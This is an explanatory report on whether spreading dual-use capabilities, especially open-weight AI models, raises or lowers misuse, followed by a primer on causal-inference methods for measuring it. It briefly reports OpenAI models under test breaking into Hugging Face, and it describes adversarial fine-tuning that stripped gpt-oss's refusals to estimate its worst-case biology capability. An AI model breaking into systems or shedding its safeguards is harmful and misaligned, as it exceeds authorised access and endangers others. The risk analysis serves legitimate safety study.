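# Does Wider Access to Dangerous or Protective Capabilities Reduce Misuse? The Evidence, and What It Implies for Open AI

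## The claim that wide access protects people

Many technologies let people both do harm and prevent it. A robber or a shopkeeper can use a handgun, and a program that finds flaws in software can help an intruder or the engineer trying to keep intruders out. In this report, a capability is any such tool, weapon, device or piece of knowledge, diffusion is its spread from few holders to many, and misuse is its deliberate use to harm others. People have long disputed whether diffusion raises or lowers misuse in gun policy, computer security and nuclear strategy. Since 2015 they have also argued about it for artificial intelligence (AI).

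Supporters of wide access argue that most people mean no harm. If everyone has a capability, this majority can protect itself against the few who would abuse it, and no small group can use a monopoly to dominate the rest. If governments or companies restrict the capability, supporters argue, determined attackers will get around the restriction while everyone else goes without. Opponents argue that some capabilities help attackers far more than defenders, and that giving these to everyone arms the attackers.

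In AI, the dispute centres on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts.

### From OpenAI's founding to 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to publish its results. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained the plan to the journalist Steven Levy in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over*. Musk said they wanted AI to be "widespread". Levy asked whether a Dr. Evil could use what they published. Altman replied that humanity keeps its villains in check because most humans are good, and he expected that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He worried more about a single AI vastly more powerful than everything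 else, since nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

Within days, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) reproduced the exchange in *Should AI Be Open?* and objected that it assumed somebody could control the AI. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her system for years, and Dr. Amoral, who does not test his. If Dr. Good publishes her work as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the most careless person in the world decides when the AI is first used. Alexander accepted that wide distribution made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, because many roughly equal AIs could then hold one another in check. He thought a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from weak to superhuman AI, was more likely.

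In an email reproduced by Willison (2024), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned that after a hard takeoff, "opensourcing everything" would help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) described a split over openness among AI safety researchers, many of whom feared leaving such power in a few hands.

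This early debate was mostly about accidents. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, turned it towards misuse in a July 2024 letter defending the release of its Llama models. As Time reported, he argued that open-source software had historically proved more secure, and that governments and companies with a lot of computing power could use their own AI to police "less sophisticated actors". He wrote that this would hold as long as everyone had access to similar generations of models. His argument relied on the good side having more computing power, rather than on the number of good people, as Altman's had. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, replied that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". Zuckerberg was more cautious a year later, when SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted him saying that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose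 to open source".

The argument returned in July 2026, after OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the attack when closed models refused. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that attackers ignore guardrails, defenders need the same capabilities, and open source is the fastest way to get them to everyone. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared a model to a hammer because its effect depends more on the user than on the maker, and wrote that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer".

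Much of the industry backed them. By the count in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July hosted by Nvidia. Google and OpenAI joined, although both sell mostly closed models, as Axios noted in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not. Companies on both sides have commercial interests, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models, which undercut Anthropic's prices.

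Zuckerberg then set out the fullest version yet of this argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, where he called balance of power "the foundation of safety". He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He also argued that one person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that skill, every system would become more secure.

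His practical proposals favor defenders more than his thought experiments do. He wrote that society must make sure defenders always have more power and resources than bad actors, and he wants developers to give the US government unfinished versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems before the models' release. Protection would then come partly from wide access and partly from the defenders' head start, a combination that a study of wide access alone would not test.

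### Four claims inside the argument

People who defend wide access usually make several claims at once, and any of these can be true while the others are false.

Deterrence is the mechanism most familiar from the gun debate. A robber who suspects that any passer-by may be armed may give up on the robbery, so people who carry guns protect people who do not. Writers on AI seldom argue from deterrence alone. In Altman's version, many AIs stop attackers, and in Zuckerberg's, well-equipped institutions do; neither relied on attackers being deterred. Data can test the claim that deterrence reduces misuse, since attacks should fall where more people hold the capability.

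The many-eyes claim is that the more people who can look for flaws, the more flaws get found and fixed. The signatories of the Nvidia-hosted letter expect many teams to discover and repair vulnerabilities that a single company would miss. Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East adds that invitation-only programmes for the strongest hacking models cannot list the next victim in advance and leave out most of the developing world, so a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta must defend itself with whatever is public. This claim is also about misuse, and researchers can measure how fast owners repair flaws after a release and how many intrusions happen in the meantime. The claim requires flaws to be both found and fixed, which are separate steps often taken by different people.

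Some argue that attackers will get the capability anyway. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander adapts an old gun slogan to make the point: "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". If that is right, a release adds few attackers, but it can reduce harm only through deterrence or repair. The claim also depends on the timing and the attacker. A foreign intelligence service may have the capability already, a criminal gang may get it next year, and a bored teenager may never get it unless somebody posts it online. Records of which tools attackers used before and after a release can show how much of the claim is true.

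The remaining claim is that concentrated control is itself a danger. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warned of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can use the best systems only by joining a handful of secretive companies, and wrote that "Safety is error correction." Ben Brooks, in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), feared a "digital feudalism" in which people depend on services they cannot inspect or control. Data on harm can test a small part of this claim, for instance by counting break-ins at closed providers, but the claim is mostly about freedom and political power. Someone could accept that open models cause more hacking and still prefer them to rule by three or four companies, and data on intrusions would not prove that person wrong.

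Mixing this last claim with the others causes much confusion. Platformer, a technology newsletter, criticised Zuckerberg's essay for redefining AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the question is also whether people can control the systems. Distributing a model does not necessarily distribute power, either. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed that open-source AI protects people but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems (quoted in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

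### The case against

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known version of the opposing argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think the answer depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders. In their view, AI often favours attackers, for reasons that have little to do with how many defenders have a copy.

An attacker needs to find only one overlooked flaw, while a defender has to find and close all of them. Repairs also spread slowly. Software that updates itself often, such as the Chrome browser, can stay fairly resilient, but power and water systems can go years or even decades without a fix because the machines cannot stop, the supplier has gone out of business, or the system needs one particular old program to work. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI made the same point against Delangue,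 saying that a ransomware crew changes tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). A better tool for finding flaws does little for a hospital if nobody there can install the repairs.

Some harms may have no defence to distribute. An engineered virus can spread while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and many natural viruses still have no cure. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his answer to the open letter that he fears capable models could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, he argued, as it did when the US government rushed out COVID-19 vaccines. Protecting a population takes far longer than patching a server. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, an Effective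 Altruism Forum post that starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source, describes human bodies as "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface".

Releasing weights is also irreversible. A closed developer can repair or withdraw a model after someone finds a way past its safeguards, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The advocates concede this. The signatories of the open letter wrote that released weights are beyond the developer's control, and the Chinese company Z.ai acknowledged the same while promoting its GLM-5.3 model as an "open shield", according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

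The claim's opponents would still allow wide access in some cases. Hendrycks and colleagues would spread technology widely where it favours defence, and restrict it only where it favours offence and the possible harm is catastrophic. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and agrees with much of the open letter. He disputes its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers", and he wants mandatory testing of capable models before release to settle such questions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, with each model's tier based on a risk assessment.

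The two sides come closest to a direct disagreement about facts in biology, where the record is thin. Zuckerberg admitted that there are few precedents, but said that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem, perhaps because there is no money in it. Alexander, now neutral on open weights, noted that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that, with limited expertise, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Sarin is a chemical weapon and cannot spread from person to person, so the attack is better evidence of intent and some competence than of what a pathogen would do.

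Zuckerberg and Alexander both rely on responding after harm occurs. Zuckerberg would adjust the strategy if harmful examples appear, and Alexander expects a small disaster to prompt restrictions before a large one happens. This plan is weaker because released weights cannot be recalled, so new rules could restrict only later models. Alexander himself notes that such attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no small disaster first.

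### Four ways that access changes harm

Wider access could change the amount of harm in four ways, which can all happen at once.

Access can create more attackers. If a video shows how to open a popular bicycle lock with the barrel of a pen, some people who would never have learned to pick a lock will steal bicycles. The number of new thieves depends on how many people wanted to steal a bicycle and lacked only the skill.

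Wide access to protection can deter attackers. For example, burglars may avoid a street where many households keep a dog, and if they cannot tell from outside which houses have one, the households without a dog are safer too.

Wider access can help people find weaknesses and get them fixed. For example, a tenant might discover that a plastic card opens her building's front door and show the landlord, who can then change the latch. The building becomes safer only once he does, and until then anyone else who knows the trick can walk in.

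Access can also displace harm, moving attacks from protected targets to unprotected ones. If a cyclist buys a heavy lock and the thief takes the next bicycle on the rack instead, the cyclist is better off but the number of thefts is the same.

Advocates of wide access are counting on deterrence and repair, and they argue that most serious attackers would have had the capability anyway. Opponents expect many new attackers and slow repair. Both sides say little about displacement, which can make protection look better than it is. If large banks harden their systems with AI and ransomware crews turn to hospitals instead, each bank will record an improvement even though the total number of attacks hasn't changed.

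## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The claim that wide access reduces misuse is too vague to test. A testable version specifies the capability, who gets it, what the alternative to giving them access is, which harm should fall, and over what period. Careful researchers who differ on just one of these can reach opposite conclusions from the same events.

### Which capability

One release often contains several capabilities. The announcement of a software flaw may include a description of it, working code that attacks it (an exploit) and a fix. The fix helps defenders and the exploit saves attackers work, so a study that treats the announcement as one thing measures their combined effect. The term "open AI" also covers several things. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) separates a model's data, code and weights from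 the finished product built around them, which may have its own safety filters. A developer can open any of these and keep the rest closed.

Even the capability of a single set of weights can vary, because users can change them. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its staff trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the ordinary version scored zero on one written biology test because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the human experts on that test, although it still trailed them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Testing only the ordinary version would have made the model look harmless on that measure, so the risk of misuse should be judged by what an attacker can get the weights to do.

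### Who gains access

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more, and listed the factors that determine the answer. The same factors apply to most capabilities.

One factor is counterfactual possession, meaning whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway. Publishing a way to open a certain lock mostly informs homeowners if burglars already know it, but mostly informs burglars if only locksmiths do. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the chance that another researcher would publish the same result. That makes sense for a rule covering a whole field, since otherwise every researcher could justify publishing by saying that someone else would. But a company deciding whether to release a model has to consider what its rivals will release.

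The effect of wider access also depends on how well each side can absorb and apply the knowledge. A paper on virus engineering is of little use to a reader without a laboratory, as is a security warning to a firm with no staff to read it.

Attackers need only the knowledge and the capacity to use it. For defenders to benefit, an effective fix has to be possible, publication has to attract enough people to find it, and somebody has to get the fix to everyone at risk without too great a burden.

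The people who gain most from publication are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill a "Goldilocks zone". A centrifuge design for enriching uranium is useless to a street gang and already known to a nuclear power, but it could save years for a state that has engineers and no design. A ready-made tool shifts the zone toward less skilled people. "Script kiddies", hackers who run other people's programs because they cannot write their own, gain little from a technical description of a flaw and a great deal from exploit code. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models AI releases mathematically and finds that opportunistic attackers with almost no other route to a capability gain nearly its full value from a release.

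Open-weight models can lower the band further. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide the people who might misuse a model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with nearly the resources of the model's developer. Ordinary users cannot remove a large model's safeguards, but a professional team can do it once and post the result for anyone to download. A study that tested only whether ordinary users could remove the safeguards would miss this.

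Shevlane and Dafoe thought that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can usually write a repair and copy it to millions of machines for almost nothing, while attackers may well find the flaw on their own. They warned that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion from computer security without checking whether it fitted. Many harmful uses of AI target people and institutions instead of code. A forged voice on the telephone exploits a parent's trust in a child, which no software patch can fix. A detector might help, but it would have to reach every telephone and keep up with better forgeries.

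A current AI model falls on both sides of this distinction, since the same weights can find repairable flaws in software and write convincing frauds. Evidence that releasing the model helped software defenders would not show how it affected fraud victims.

### Compared with what

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss also show that the answer can depend on the comparison. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, one of the company's closed models, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. But it was generally stronger than other open-weight models, and it beat DeepSeek R1 by about 3 to 5 points on average in tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. The release therefore added little for an attacker who could have tricked o3 into helping, but it added something for one whose account OpenAI would have closed, because rival open models are the better baseline for that attacker.

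Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability, and OpenAI released it. The researchers had not given the rival models the same hostile training, so the real gap between those models and gpt-oss was probably smaller. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product.

The name for this kind of comparison is marginal risk: the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned it into a procedure with six steps. Some of the 25 authors worked at organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but they did not use the procedure to clear open models of everything. Their analysis of fake sexual images of real people, made without consent, shows how it works:

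1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups targeting people they know or public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and an earlier bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removals across platforms.
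4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users had adapted open models to depict particular people, which put the technique within reach of non-experts, and there were documented victims.
5. Ask how easily new defences could cope. Some of the models run on a telephone, so stopping their spread is not realistic, though platforms can still act against specially adapted models and the images themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Safeguards in future models, for example, would do nothing about the models already released.

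They judged the added risk considerable. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same tools. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the offence-defence balance.

Those judgements date from February 2024. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, covering seven kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but concluded that the research then available could not establish how much risk open models added. The assumptions behind the judgement on software have since become more doubtful. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that two closed models in April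 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded.

Good baselines are still scarce. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says the extra risk of open models over closed ones is still unclear. One approach, from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is to first estimate the chance of each harm without AI, using historical frequencies and incident reports, and then estimate what AI adds.

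If each developer measures marginal risk against the last model released, every increase can look small while the total keeps growing, as Tse and colleagues point out. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the expected harm by 5%. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, yet the expected harm ends up 63% higher. Comparing the tenth model with the ninth may suit a company deciding on one release, but a government deciding whether to allow the whole series needs to compare the tenth with the world before the first.

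The procedure also does not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot cover kinds of misuse nobody has thought of.

### Which harm, and how to count it

Suppose a software maker knows of 100 flaws in its products, and attackers use 2 of them. The company then gives its engineers a better tool for finding flaws, and the list grows to 250, while attackers still use 2. The company could announce that the risk per known flaw has fallen by 60%, from 2% to 0.8%, even though the number of flaws under attack has not changed.

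The share is useful to an engineer deciding which repair to do first, because it gives the odds that a given flaw on the list will matter. It is a bad measure of whether the tool reduced misuse, because the tool made the list longer. If the number of flaws attackers used had risen from 2 to 3, the share would still have fallen, to 1.2%, even though misuse had increased. Before trusting a share, a reader should check whether wider access could have changed the denominator.

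Counts can mislead too. If the number of computers in use doubles while break-ins stay level, the average computer is half as likely to be broken into. Attacks on two flaws could have two victims or two million, so the number of break-ins or the amount of money lost is usually closer to what people care about.

Because of displacement, the answer can also depend on whose harm a study counts. A later section compares hidden and visible anti-theft devices for cars on this point.

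Past records can also mislead when a harm is rare and very large. Suppose wide access to some capability cuts attacks that kill one person each from 1,000 a year to 500, but adds a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000. The expected death toll rises from 1,000 a year to 1,500. Yet ten years of records would have about a 90% chance of containing no large attack, and a researcher using them would then report that access had halved the deaths.

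### Over what period

Wide access can be harmful early and protective later, even if nothing changes except how much of the capability both sides have. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show this with a simple model of two sides searching the same software for flaws. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it too. If the software has $N$ flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find $A$ of them and the defender's is enough to find $D$, the attacker can expect to hold this many usable flaws:

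$$\min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

Suppose a piece of software has 10 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them at random with equal effort. If each finds 1, there is a 9 in 10 chance that they found different ones, so the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws, meaning flaws the defender missed. That number rises to 1.6 when each finds 2 and peaks at 2.5 when each finds 5, then falls to 1.6 when each finds 8 and to zero when each finds all 10. Better tools for everyone help the attacker at first, because two people searching a large space rarely find the same things. Later they help the defender, who has by then found most of the flaws. Studies of the early and late stages could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

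Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of armies defending a border, and they set out conditions that are enough to produce it. The defence wins wherever it is fully in place, and it can eventually cover every point. Until it does, there are gaps worth attacking, and closing all of them is enough to stop the attack.

Missile defence probably cannot cover every point. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works half the time, 10 missiles produce 5 hits on average and 100 produce 50. Adding equal numbers on both sides keeps increasing the hits, because the ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors without their getting in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage with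 pathogens, and that AI may increase it.

The software model assumes that the two sides' discoveries overlap only by chance. But if everyone uses the same AI model, they may tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap would favour the defender, which is a reason to give both sides the same tool.

In the model, a flaw is also closed as soon as the defender finds it. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) instead treats repairs as a queue, which keeps growing if flaws arrive faster than staff can deal with them. In the example above, if both sides find 8 flaws but the defender has time to repair only 3, the attacker expects 5.6 usable flaws instead of 1.6. That number rises if both sides find more flaws and the defender can still repair only 3. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes open-source projects as especially exposed, since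 AI can multiply the flaw reports they receive without giving them more people to check the reports and fix the flaws.

Defenders benefit from having a tool before attackers do, as long as they can use the extra time for repairs. AISI describes the gap between the best closed models and the open models that trail them as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the closed ones. A study that ends the day an open model catches up would measure the benefit of this head start but miss any later effects.

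### Five cases

These choices differ for each kind of capability. The table gives a reasonable way to make them in five cases. A study based on different choices may be answering a different question.

| Capability | Who gains most | Compared with what | Harm to count | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun carried in public | Adults whom the old rules kept from carrying | The old rules, under which some people already carried, legally or not | All violent crime, including attacks on people without guns | Years, as more people start to carry |
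| Tracker hidden in a car | Owners who fit one, and perhaps their neighbours | The same area without trackers | Thefts of all cars, in nearby areas too | Long enough for thieves to learn about trackers and adapt |
| Exploit code for a known flaw | Attackers who could not write it, and defenders testing their own systems | What attackers could build from the description or the repair | Break-ins, rather than the share of flaws attacked | From publication until most owners have installed the repair |
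| Centrifuge design | States with engineers but no design | The time they would need to develop, buy or steal one | The chance and scale of nuclear use, along with any wars deterred | Decades |
| Open-weight model, including altered copies | People whom closed providers would refuse, and defenders who need to run it themselves | Closed models and earlier open ones, for one release or the whole series | Break-ins, fraud, fake images and biological attacks, each separately | From release onward, with no end date, since nobody can recall the weights |

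## Choosing a fair comparison, and how comparisons fail

Every row of that table relies on a comparison with an outcome nobody can observe, such as how much crime a state would have had if it had not changed its gun law. Researchers have to estimate that outcome from earlier years or other places, and their choice of comparison can change the answer. Identification is economists' term for the reasoning that justifies treating the difference between the actual outcome and the estimate as an effect of the change.

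### Three ways to build a comparison

In this invented example, one state lets every adult carry pepper spray from the start of year 4, while three other states keep their bans. The figures below are robberies per 100,000 people.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that allows pepper spray in year 4 | 200 | 190 | 200 | 170 |
| Its neighbour | 190 | 170 | 150 | 110 |
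| State P | 240 | 230 | 250 | 215 |
| State Q | 140 | 130 | 125 | 115 |
| Blend of 60% P and 40% Q | 200 | 190 | 200 | 175 |

The simplest study compares robberies in the state before and after the law. They fell from 200 to 170, but they also fell in the three states where pepper spray stayed illegal. Something else was pushing crime down, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from the law's. The comparison therefore does not show that the law prevented 30 robberies, as its supporters claim.

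Difference-in-differences removes whatever affects both places equally. It takes the change in the place that gained access and subtracts the change in a place that did not:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{adopter after} - \text{adopter before}) - (\text{other after} - \text{other before})$$

With the neighbour as the other place, this gives (170 − 200) − (110 − 150) = +10, so the law now seems to have caused 10 robberies instead of preventing 30.

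The subtraction works only if both states would have changed by the same amount without the law, an assumption called parallel trends. Nobody can check this fully, because nobody sees the adopter's year 4 without the law. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2021) describes a partial check, which is to see whether the two states moved together before the law. Here, the neighbour's robberies had been falling by 20 a year while the adopter's hardly moved, so some of the neighbour's fall of 40 probably came from a trend the adopter didn't share, and the +10 is probably too high.

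The assumption also depends on whether change is measured in counts or percentages. The neighbour's robberies fell by 40, or 27%. If the adopter's robberies would have fallen by the same percentage without the law, they would have reached about 147, and the law would seem to have added 23 robberies instead of 10. Researchers comparing places with very different starting levels should state whether they assume equal changes in counts or in percentages, and whether the result holds under the other assumption.

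When no single place is a good match, researchers can use a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several places without the policy, with the weights chosen to match the adopter before the change. In the table, 60% of state P plus 40% of state Q exactly matches the adopter's first three years. In year 4 the synthetic control reaches 175 and the adopter reaches 170, so by this method the law seems to have prevented 5 robberies. The three methods have estimated the same law's effect as −30, +10 and −5 robberies.

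*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2020) illustrates the method with the economic effect of German reunification in 1990. The average income of 16 industrial countries did not track West Germany's even before reunification. A blend of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands tracked West Germany's income closely from 1960 to 1990. Because the blend contains only five countries and its weights are public, readers can challenge the choice of countries. If reunification drew investment away from Austria, for example, then the blend's income after 1990 was lower than it would have been without reunification, and the study understated the income West Germans lost.

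To judge whether a gap of 5 robberies could be chance, the researcher pretends that each of the other states adopted the law in year 4 and builds a blend for each. If several of those states also show gaps of 5 or more, the real gap could easily be chance. With 20 comparison states, the strongest possible result is that the adopter has the largest gap of the 21, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time. Abadie warns that small effects in a single place are hard to tell from its ordinary ups and downs. He also warns that a blend can match a short record by luck, especially when there are many candidate places. The three years in the table would be far too few.

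### What goes wrong

People often buy protection because they are afraid. If burglaries rise in some towns one year and gun sales rise there the next, a survey of many towns will find more burglaries where people own more guns, even if the guns had no effect on burglars. This reverse causation is one of the hardest problems in the dispute over guns. Similarly, a firm just shut down by ransomware buys better security software, so a survey could find the most break-ins among the best-equipped firms. The sign of reverse causation is that harm rises before access does. The order is not conclusive, though, because residents who hear that a gang is moving in may buy guns before any burglary takes place.

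Governments also react to harm. A legislature may loosen its pepper-spray law because robberies jumped from their usual 100 to 140. If the jump was temporary, robberies will fall back to 100 with or without the change, but a difference-in-differences study using a neighbour where robberies held steady would attribute the drop of 40 to the law. If the jump was the start of a long climb, the same study would attribute the rest of the climb to the law. Economists call the first pattern Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who noticed that people's earnings often drop just before they enter job training, which makes the training look more effective than it is. If harm spiked or climbed in the last few years before the change, but not in the comparison places, the study has probably measured the reason for the law as well as its effect.

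A change in the law is also a poor measure of how many people gain a capability. Suppose 10% of adults get permits to carry pepper spray, but four in five of them were already carrying it illegally. Only 2% of adults are new carriers, so a researcher who divides the change in robberies by the number of new permits will understate the effect of each new carrier fivefold.

Random mistakes in measuring access also shrink the estimate. Suppose towns with widespread alarms have 80 burglaries each and other towns have 100. If the researcher misclassifies a quarter of each group, the averages become 85 and 95, and the difference falls from 20 to 10. A finding of no effect may therefore reflect only poor data on who had alarms. The error can be worse when the measure of access changes with crime itself. Police seize more guns when there are more shootings, so counting seized guns would make gun ownership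 seem to rise with violence even if ownership never changed. Readers can check whether the result holds with a second, independent measure of access.

Displacement can fool difference-in-differences in particular. Two towns have 100 burglaries each. One fits alarms, and 20 of its burglaries move to the other:

$$(80 - 100) - (120 - 100) = -40$$

The study reports that alarms prevented 40 burglaries, although the two towns together still have 200. The study can also understate the benefit when protection spills over. If burglars become wary of the whole area and burglaries fall to 80 and 90 in the two towns, the study reports that alarms prevented 10 burglaries when they prevented 30. In both cases, burglaries in the comparison town change when its neighbour gains protection, especially near the border or among the most similar targets.

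Adding up the harm in both towns shows whether it fell or only moved, if nothing else changed. Abadie advises leaving out places that the policy may have affected, but he notes a drawback, which is that the nearest places often share the same economy and weather and so would make good comparisons.

Some harm is recorded only if someone is looking for it. For example, a company might suffer 50 intrusions a year and notice 5. If it then installs monitoring software, suffers 40 and notices 20, recorded intrusions have quadrupled while real ones have fallen by a fifth. A rise confined to minor incidents suggests this kind of error, because people usually notice severe ones even without monitoring. The problem is serious when comparing open and closed AI models. The developer of a closed model can publish the abuse it finds in its logs, but nobody keeps such logs for a model that runs on a user's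 own computer. If one closed provider reports 900 abusive accounts and researchers find 40 criminals using an open model, the difference mostly reflects how much misuse each could detect.

### When places adopt at different times

Few policies take effect everywhere at once. For decades, researchers usually combined early and late adopters in a two-way fixed effects regression. It gives each place its own baseline and each year a shift common to all places, and it produces a single estimate of the policy's effect. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille surveyed the 20 most-cited articles from each year of the *American Economic Review* from 2015 to 2019 and found that 26 of the 100 used this kind of regression.

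The method can fail badly even when trends are parallel. In the invented table below, three states allow a weapon in different years, and nothing else affects their robberies.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A, adopts in year 2 | 100 | 110 | 130 | 160 |
| State B, adopts in year 3 | 100 | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| State C, adopts in year 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 110 |

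In this example, the policy adds 10 robberies in its first year, 30 in its second and 60 in its third. The average effect over the six state-years with the policy in force is +25 robberies, but the regression estimates −3, a slight reduction.

The trouble comes from using early adopters as controls for late ones. When C adopts in year 4, every state has the policy, so the regression compares C with A and B. Robberies rise that year by 30 in A and 20 in B, because the harm there is still building up. They rise by only 10 in C, so the policy appears to have protected C. Economists call this a "forbidden comparison".

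The arithmetic is short. The regression's answer is a weighted sum of the true effects, and the weight for a state in a given year is proportional to

$$1 - (\text{share of years the state has the policy}) - (\text{share of states with it that year}) + (\text{share of all state-years with it})$$

For A in year 4, that is 1 − 3/4 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/4. After scaling the weights so that they add up to 1, A's three effects count for 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3, B's two count for 0.4 and 0, and C's one counts for 0.3:

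$$0.5(10) + 0.1(30) - 0.3(60) + 0.4(10) + 0(30) + 0.3(10) = -3$$

The largest harm in the table enters with a minus sign.

Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that the regression estimate is a weighted average of every comparison between two groups over two periods that the data allow. It has a causal meaning only if trends are parallel and the policy's effects stay constant over time. His diagnostic method lists the comparisons with their weights, so a reader can see how much of the estimate comes from comparisons with places that had already adopted the policy. In his plain-language guide, *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (2019), he suggests averaging only the other comparisons, and warns that the result will lean towards short-run effects. He also recommends showing the effect separately for each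 year since adoption, which would reveal harm that builds up over time.

de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, found the negative weights and proposed a replacement for the regression. It compares each place, in the period when it adopts, only with places that still lack the policy. In the table, A's rise of 10 in year 2 would count against B and C, and B's rise of 10 in year 3 against C. C has no valid comparison and drops out. The answer is +10, which has the right sign but covers only the first year of the policy.

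Other corrected methods follow the adopters for longer. They would add A's rise of 30 by year 3, measured against C, making the average of the three effects about +17. No method can recover the +60 from these data, because every state has the policy by year 4.

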